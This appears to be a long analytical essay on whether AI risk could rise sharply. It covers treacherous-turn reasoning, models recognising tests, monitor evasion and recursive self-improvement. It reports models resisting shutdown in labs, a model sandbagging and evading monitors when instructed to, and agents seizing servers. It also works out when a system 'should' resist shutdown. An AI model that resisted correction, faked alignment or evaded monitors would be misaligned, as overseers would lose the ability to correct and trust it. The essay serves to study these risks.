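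Even a short-lived aim may be enough to make an AI system resist some correction. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the UN panel's preliminary report, which says that AI systems in laboratories "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". Such results show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. They also make it harder to argue that a system would resist its operators only if it had some grand ambition.

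### The treacherous turn

A system with such an aim might not resist at once. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, it behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves once people can no longer stop it. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference entry, gives two reasons for the early good behavior, neither of which applies after that point. A weak system gets more of what it wants by cooperating than by force, and its operators are less likely to shut it down or change its goals if it appears friendly.

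A small calculation shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose that a system cares only about finishing a job, and that people will shut it down first with probability *s*. If it cooperates, it finishes with probability 1 − *s*. If it resists, it finishes with probability *w*, and otherwise they certainly shut it down. Resisting is better for the system only if

*w* > 1 − *s*

If the system would face a 5% chance of shutdown by cooperating, it should cooperate unless resistance would succeed more than 95% of the time. If its chance of success rose from 94% to 96%, it would switch from complete cooperation to resistance, although its aim was the same and its abilities had barely changed.

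A system with more to gain should be willing to resist at lower odds. Suppose that successful resistance would also bring it resources worth ten times as much as the original job. Success is then worth eleven times the job, so resisting is worthwhile when 11*w* > 1 − *s*. With the same 5% chance of shutdown, its chance of success must be above about 8.6%. Such a system ought to try early, when it would fail about nine times in ten. It might do better to wait and grow stronger, but developers replace their models every few months, so a system that waits may lose its chance. The quiet, perfectly timed betrayal in Bostrom's story may not be the most likely outcome.

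Goertzel doubts that the pretence would come first. He wrote in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because its lies would soon get complicated. According to the Alignment Forum entry, this depends partly on what training rewards. Many tasks reward being more capable, while relatively few reward having exactly the goals a human has. The pretence might also be easier than Goertzel supposes, because a system that is waiting can do its job well and doesn't need to lie until somebody asks a question that would expose it.

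### Good behaviour as evidence

A dangerous system might pass its tests and be released, even if developers kept it in a closed environment, put it through many realistic situations and required it to behave well in all of them.

A test is informative to the extent that safe and dangerous systems would perform differently on it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. Suppose also that a safe system would pass every test, while a dangerous one that cannot recognise tests would have a 10% chance of failing each one. If the system passes 50 tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.06%. But if a dangerous system would recognise every test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the system passes.

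Many cases lie between these two. For example, a dangerous system that recognised nine tests in ten, and failed a tenth of the others, would fail 1% of all tests. Fifty passes would lower the chance that the system is dangerous only to about 6%, and lowering it to 0.06% would take more than 500. Each pass is much weaker evidence of safety here, but developers can partly compensate by running more tests, provided that the unrecognised tests differ from one another. Adding tests that the system can recognise by the same clue doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to add checkers that share a blind spot.

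#### Danaher's objection

The legal scholar John Danaher argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that Bostrom's idea proves too much. He compares it with a reply to an argument against God's existence. Atheists argue that some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is pointless, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge whether suffering serves some greater good. Critics say this reply leads to moral paralysis, because someone who accepted it and found an injured child in the woods could not tell whether helping would prevent an evil or frustrate a good.

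Danaher reads Bostrom as arguing that an AI system's good behavior doesn't show that it is safe, because the system may be pretending. A system that seems stupid may likewise be hiding its abilities. By this reasoning, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already be waiting to turn on people. Even years of benefits wouldn't rule this out, because a system that was waiting would provide them too. Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to call this absurd, reject the treacherous turn as Bostrom describes it, and go back to careful testing. The other is to take it seriously, in which case people should be far more frightened than Bostrom is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He asks what standard of possibility the debate should use, since at present a scenario seems to count merely because nobody can exclude it.

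Both responses go too far if systems recognise tests only some of the time, because good behaviour is then still weak evidence. Concealment is also a skill, one that Watson showed no sign of, and systems will probably be bad at it before they are good at it. Bostrom himself accepts that people might catch an AI system in the brief moment after it first thinks of deceiving them, though he fears that it could quickly hide the thought. If abilities grow gradually, that moment could last for several generations of models.

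Danaher also likens the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom because a system with a conflicting aim would have a reason to act differently once its situation changed, while nobody has a particular reason to expect tomorrow's sunrise to differ from today's. Similarly, a bank regulator can distrust the results of inspections announced in advance without doubting all experience.

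Still, Danaher is right that the possibility of a treacherous turn is no reason to think a system dangerous. It only removes a reason for thinking the system safe. In the example, the chance of danger was 10% both before and after the perfect test results. Any estimate of the danger, whether 10% or 90%, needs other evidence, such as what the system's training rewarded.

### Whether models recognise tests

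*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, and asked each model questions such as whether an interaction seemed to serve a practical purpose. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

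Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the real work in the study came from public sources and may not resemble what companies see. The models' task was also easier than it would be in practice, because someone had asked them the question. The researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would recognise unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

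Models sometimes bring up evaluation without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of scheming test runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

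A model may recognise a test without acting on it. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, but they cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of being in a test also changed its safety-related behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a simulation because it has recognised that nobody can get hurt, which is one possible explanation for GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

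A score of 89% is also far below what a system would need if it were hiding bad behavior until it was no longer being tested. If one mistake would expose it, the system would have to behave well whenever it had the slightest doubt, and that might cover much of its real work. This is a real protection for now, but it weakens as models get better at telling tests from real work.

Tests can give misleading results even when a model isn't deceiving anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

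### Whether people can still read the reasoning

If behaviour is weak evidence, overseers can look for evidence of what causes it. For language models, the most convenient source is the reasoning they write out before acting. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The company's more detailed safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, describes the decrease as "substantial". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

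Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do this, so they measure its ability to do it rather than its inclination. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

Weaker monitoring also makes OpenAI's better news about Astra less reassuring. In the company's simulation of coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitor caught half as large a share. The first explanation is more likely to account for most of the difference, because plenty of misbehaviour shows up in what a model does, whatever it writes.

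Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so it can do more of its computing without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the design further until no one could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on written reasoning.

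### Speed, copies and resources

An AI system could evade its overseers without taking power from them. Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems might acquire power. The systems might be much better than people at useful skills such as making money or developing weapons. They might be very numerous, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power to them, for example by letting AI control an army's drones.

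AI systems can make up for a lack of brilliance with numbers and speed. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, does the equivalent of 30 eight-hour days of work every day. In one day, a thousand copies do work that would take one person about 115 years, at 260 working days a year. The people overseeing them don't get any faster. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than a day.

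The usual objection is that a capable system does not automatically have the resources it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards alongside capability among the conditions for a catastrophe that an AI system causes by itself. Copies of a system need computers, and computers need electricity, spare parts and people to install them. A system that turned against humanity today would still need people to keep its power stations running. The July agents' skill at hacking did not help them when an outside process apparently shut many of them down.

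This is a strong objection to anyone who assumes intelligence can overcome any obstacle. It is weaker against the four-step argument, because a locked cell is a poor description of how people use AI. The July agents started without access to Hugging Face and obtained it themselves. Companies also give their agents passwords, budgets and authority over other software, because agents aren't much use without them. The objection does suggest that a permanent loss of control would take more than one clever system and one careless laboratory. People would probably have to hand over a lot to AI first, including much of the physical work that keeps computers running.

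### Whether there would be a second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they could not do so with AI systems strong enough to overpower people. Developers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems, but the methods have to work on the stronger ones. The first system that strong is therefore also the first real test, and if the methods fail, they argue, nobody will be able to correct them.

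The risk depends heavily on whether engineers can try again after a failure. Suppose a new safety method has an even chance of working, and that after each failure engineers can replace it with another that also has an even chance. They have about a 97% chance of finding one that works within five attempts, but only a 50% chance if they get a single attempt. Even if we are fairly optimistic about the engineers, the risk is large if they can't try again after the first serious failure.

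Sienicki and Sienicki are right that it takes a separate argument to show such a disaster would be the last. A disaster is permanent only if attempts to intervene fail and people cannot recover afterwards. People are spread widely and live in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild. A disaster could also be permanent without causing extinction, if people lived comfortably for centuries but had no realistic way of regaining influence over their future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first powerful misaligned system to win outright. But if it only partly succeeded, or if other systems of similar strength were helping people to stop it, people could have a second attempt.

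Developers can also test safeguards by instructing a model to defeat them. OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and learned something about the monitors before a real attempt exposed their weaknesses. A safeguard that withstands such a test may also withstand a model that tries to defeat it without being told to. However, the test is less informative if the model doesn't try hard, and a model that could recognise the test might not show everything it can do.

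## AI systems that speed up AI research

The second argument for a sharp rise in risk is that AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers. Better systems would then produce better successors faster, and years of progress might take months. Developers learn how to control AI systems by testing safeguards on the models they have, and they may soon have much less time to apply the lessons before the next model arrives.

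Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), two of its researchers point out that people use the term in very different ways. Some people count any feedback from current models to future ones, and by that definition it has already begun. Others require feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says of this stage, "We are not there yet".

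### Good's claim and Chalmers's premises

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

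Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. For example, the first machine might design one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would improve on its maker, as Good said it would, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

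The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI above human level will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI above human level, AI far above it will follow soon after.

Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The first premise is a forecast, and the best systems of late 2026 still fail at most long professional tasks. People could also decide not to close that gap, but the premise excludes that case as a defeater.

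The objection to the second premise is that a method good enough to reach human level may not go further. A system that learns mainly from human examples could run out of better examples to learn from. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry. Its authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, add that models already learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results. Learning this way will be harder in biology, where checking may require a slow experiment.

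The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, quoted in the forum post *Why AI may not foom*. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns are an objection to this too. By "soon after" Chalmers meant within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still expect the risk to rise gradually. An argument for a sharp rise also needs an estimate of how quickly AI would improve.

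### A model of the feedback

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research labour it can supply on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research that anyone has done so far. A simple model is

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Doubling the total amount of research doubles the software level, *S*, if *r* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *r* is 0.5. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to *S*, because better software provides a larger or faster workforce.

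Each doubling of *S* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the workforce has also doubled by then, so the time required changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

At *r* = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is below 1, the work grows faster, so each doubling takes longer. In this table, the first doubling takes six months.

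| *r* | Change in each doubling time | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 1.35 | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | × 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | × 0.89 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. If *r* is 0.7, progress never stops, but most of it comes too late to count as an explosion.

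With *r* at 1.2, the equations give infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years, which is impossible. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after training it.

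In the model, reaching human level does not in itself change anything. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model, in which the feedback can become self-amplifying at any level of capability. Human ability matters only as a rough guide to when AI could replace researchers. Because AI's skills develop unevenly, that could happen well before AI can do most other jobs. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research early because it takes place mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success.

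### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues use. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the dividing line of 1. However, the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average these estimates and calculate that, if nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. They use a slightly richer model, in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6. This is generous because, as Ord explains, the economic theory behind such models normally assumes that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, since they duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only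 doubled the pace, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about two years instead of a year and a half. The result depends far more on whether *r* is above 1 than on this assumption.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour crudely, by counting authors on published papers. Some of the progress they credited to researchers may have required chips, which companies were buying in far greater numbers during the period studied. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

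Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for a similar quantity, which is too close to the threshold to settle the question. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, while the research effort behind them, counting both people and computing power, has also tripled each year.

### Limits on computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

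Those 20 million researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the few thousand people who do the work now, and fewer if the same chips also have to run the researchers. The model can include this limit by assuming that each doubling of *S* multiplies useful research effort by 2^*a* instead of 2. Progress then speeds up only if *r* is above 1/*a*, rather than above 1. When *a* is one half, *r* has to be above 2. With *r* at 1.4, each doubling would then take 16% longer than the last, compared with 18% less time without the limit.

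Nobody knows the real value of *a*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may be able to avoid scaling up experiments this much by learning more from small ones, as they already do to some extent.

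Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If it operates at 50% of its possible efficiency, even perfect researchers can only double its speed. AI may also improve quickly at work that a computer can score, such as optimising algorithms, and much more slowly at work that requires judgement. This would limit the risk from accidents that depend on judgement or long-range planning, but it would help less against accidents like the Hugging Face attack, because hacking is also easy for a computer to score.

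### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September, which rates research tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It does not yet work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

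The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the company makes progress. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work only about 35% faster, though Claude's help with the rest would add to this. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, METR thinks Anthropic's internal use of AI likely contributed to the faster improvement. Other causes, such as more chips, may also have contributed.

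Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their figures, making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. For the loop to sustain itself, each added point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive, after its models' scores had risen by 16 points (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4).

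The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, and the two METR researchers among them write that they "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration. Even below the threshold, feedback can speed up progress. In their model, a gain of 9% against a threshold of 15% would eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as with no feedback.

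Other company figures point towards acceleration. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, and Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. However, agents may spend much of that effort on work that nobody uses. Naam found slower progress in OpenAI's internal records of real research tasks than METR's trend predicts, which supports this caution. Those records are also self-reported, but OpenAI has little reason to publish figures that make its agents look worse than they are.

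Chan and colleagues conclude that AI research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it. Some of them work for companies that benefit when people believe this, though the paper also recommends rules that those companies might find expensive. Their best-supported claim is that an explosion is consistent with the evidence. They do not give a probability, and one would be hard to defend because *r* is so uncertain.

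### How a faster pace could cause accidents

Faster progress would leave less time to find faults. Microsoft's defective fix ran for more than three months before anything triggered the fault, and AI models will also have faults that appear only in unusual conditions. If such faults take an average of three months of use to appear, people will see about 78% of them in a model replaced after four and a half months, but only 14% in one replaced after two weeks. AI testers could find many faults sooner, but they would help less with faults that appear only when millions of people are using the system.

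Replacing a model removes its faults unless the next model inherits them. Inheritance becomes more likely when the old model writes the training data, designs the tests and judges the results. Pistillo and colleagues call the worst version a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system passes its aims to successors that are better at pursuing them. This is still a hypothesis. If each generation had a 2% chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of ten generations would acquire one. The flaw would be a much bigger problem if every later generation inherited it than if it lasted for only one.

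Tests would also go out of date. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, a developer's newest software would become about 1.6 times as efficient during a three-month outside evaluation. At ten times that rate, it would become about 100 times as efficient. An evaluator could hardly assume that the newest system would behave like the one tested, although greater efficiency does not necessarily mean greater danger. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

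People may hand safety work to the AI systems they are worried about. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It says that automated monitors check every action before it takes effect and flag about 100,000 records a week for further review, of which people see about 50. Reviewing so few can be enough if the monitors pick the right 50, but a monitor built on a similar model may miss what the agent missed. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

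Pistillo and colleagues go too far in treating the 26% figure as a sign that companies are handing over safety assessments and release decisions. A person still supervises the work that Claude "leads", and they themselves report that people keep control of the most consequential decisions. AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic reports that in one week in July, safety research used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research, compared with 6% for its research as a whole. That is only one week of data, and Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of how much attention safety gets.

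Companies will nevertheless have a growing incentive to cut human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. The underlying rule is Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of a process almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes at most

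1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. Automating the first 5% of the work therefore gains about 5%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, from ten times the original to twenty. If the last 10% is mostly safety review, a company that is behind its rivals can double its pace by halving the time its staff spend checking.

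## The case for a gradual rise or none

Both arguments for a sharp rise depend on a change that people cannot keep up with, either because AI systems learn to resist correction or because AI research starts to move too fast. Some critics expect every dangerous ability to appear first in a weaker form that people can study. Others think institutions decide how much power AI systems get, or that developers could build many limited services instead of one powerful agent. Some researchers expect severe harm to build up slowly, without AI crossing any particular threshold of ability. These positions conflict on several points, and not all of them are reassuring.

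### Weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has made the best-known argument for continuity. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system would be easier to build and still extremely useful, so companies will build and sell it first. By the time any system could overpower humanity, systems nearly as capable would already have changed the economy and the way people do research.

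Christiano has also proposed a test of his view, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If he is right, the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so even his gradual path would bring rapid change. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

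In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's fears. He expects AI systems to get gradually better at the kind of research people do, so he denies that self-improvement is a crucial threshold. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to act, because training rewards impressive results and would tend to weed out a system that held back. And he argues that systems able to double the pace of AI research should be able to speed up safety research too.

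Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that safety methods have to work on the first critical attempt, but disagrees that people can learn nothing useful beforehand. For example, researchers can study deception in models too weak to get away with it.

He still does not think the risk is low. He writes that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. He also expects that companies can build valuable products without solving the underlying safety problem, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it.

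#### A few years with human-level systems

The risk depends heavily on how much time passes between human-level systems and much stronger ones. If it is several years, millions of copies of the weaker systems will already exist when the stronger ones appear. Overseers could use those copies to look for security flaws, test safeguards and watch the newer models. A system trying to escape control would then have to outwit all of those copies as well as the staff of one company.

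Chess ratings offer a rough way to picture this. Treat concealment as a contest between an AI system and its overseers, and let *D* be the overseers' lead in rating points. Under the Elo formula used in chess, the share of hidden failures they catch would be

correction rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a lead of 400 points, the overseers catch about 91%. If each new model gains 100 points and the overseers do not improve, the share they catch falls to 50% after four models and 9% after eight. The decline is gradual, with no drop larger than 14 percentage points from one model to the next, but it takes only 16 months if a new model comes out every two months. If the overseers also gain 100 points with each model, because they use AI themselves, they keep catching about 91%.

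Continuity therefore gives people time to notice that the correction rate is falling, but they still have to act to keep it high. That time might be short, because a continuous rise can still be steep. Tom Davidson's forecast, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, was about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

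People who expect a sharp rise also reply that even a slow approach ends with a step from systems that cannot overpower people to systems that can. Many things change at that step. The stronger systems have more to gain from resisting, for instance, and earlier models may have written much of their code. If 24 such differences matter, and researchers have a 90% chance of preparing properly for each one, they have only about an 8% chance of preparing for all of them (0.9 to the 24th power).

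This calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every oversight is fatal and that one safeguard never makes up for the failure of another. The result also depends heavily on the probability assumed for each difference. If the chance of preparing for each one is 99%, the chance of preparing for all 24 is 79%. The reply does show that a long record of success with weaker systems doesn't guarantee success at the last step. But it doesn't show that the last step will probably fail, which would require identifying the differences that are likely to defeat the safeguards.

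A different worry comes up in the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Progress might be gradual until a system can do research without people, and then jump, because it would be hard to stop at a system that can do this but is not much better than its makers. There might then be no period of years with human-level systems.

If Christiano is right, the correction rate should decline over several generations of models, and people should see clumsy attempts at concealment well before skilful ones. If a developer discovered that a model had hidden serious misconduct for months, and careful tests of its predecessors had shown no sign of attempted concealment, that would be strong evidence against his view.

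### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Yudkowsky and others who expect a jump often point to human evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, but only people build spacecraft. A modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology. Chimpanzees were under no selection pressure to become a little better at science, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

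The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, which the group counted as a discontinuity of 95 years.

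*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events across 38 trends that clearly broke with the past, each worth more than a century of earlier progress. About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. The share for technologies in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as its author supposes for comparison, the share would be 8%.

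The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Nor did the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

This supports Christiano, but some of the jumps came from steady progress, which should worry him. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range year by year after 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic in one go. The first to do so took about 16 hours, and the record for crossing the ocean suddenly jumped to around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

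An AI system's skill at avoiding correction could work the same way. It might improve steadily for years without adding to the risk of permanent harm until it was good enough to succeed. Such a sudden jump can still be foreseeable. Grace points out that the first intercontinental missiles broke the transatlantic speed record abruptly, but that someone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted it. The equivalent for AI would be measuring how well models evade their overseers long before any of them can do it well enough to matter.

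Whether a jump appears can depend on the measure. For about a thousand years, the best explosives were between half and twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The study also found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 for everything else. That fits Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees, since both suggest that jumps are more likely in things nobody is working hard to improve. Nobody at an AI company is trying to make models better at deceiving their overseers, so that ability could jump as a side effect of training while the usefulness of AI rises smoothly. This conclusion is tentative, because Grace lists the effect of deliberate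 effort as a question the study had not answered.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that more capable AI has to be more dangerous. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can shape and control AI as they have other powerful technologies, not that it is unimportant.

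The essay distinguishes capability from power. A system's capability is what it can do in a suitable setting, while its power is its ability to change the world, which also depends on access, money and authority. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this distinction as central to the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability brings power with it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation limit how much power a capable system gains. A hospital would not let a program operate on patients just because it had passed a surgery exam. The program would first have to prove itself in less dangerous work, where one that misunderstood instructions would probably fail.

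Bostrom's treacherous turn is an obvious objection to this, since a deceptive system would deliberately perform well in the less dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for and reduce. Their view is less convincing if models recognise the tests, which they increasingly do.

The two researchers also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Their argument about safety, especially about misuse, depends on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Readers often assume it depends on slow adoption, which the researchers correct in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson written before the Hugging Face attack. Rapid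 adoption would prove their economic forecast wrong and leave less time to prepare, but it would not settle the argument about safety.

They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, because nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Five independent defences that each stop half of all attacks let through about 3% of them, while a single barrier that stops 90% lets through 10% and has no backup if somebody finds a way around it. The five defences lose much of their advantage if they share a weakness, as copies of one AI monitor would.

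Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic on some occasions than on others. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan said of preparations for catastrophic risk that there was work to do "but we're on track". He also objected that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make society less resilient by concentrating power in companies and governments. In the reply to Thompson, however, they warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience will eventually have to take harsher and less effective measures.

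Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in planning now for superintelligence. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes their comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They say that if far more powerful systems come, people will be better able to prepare for them then. This advice is sensible if there are years between the first clear signs and the danger, but bad if there are only weeks, so their position depends on something like Christiano's.

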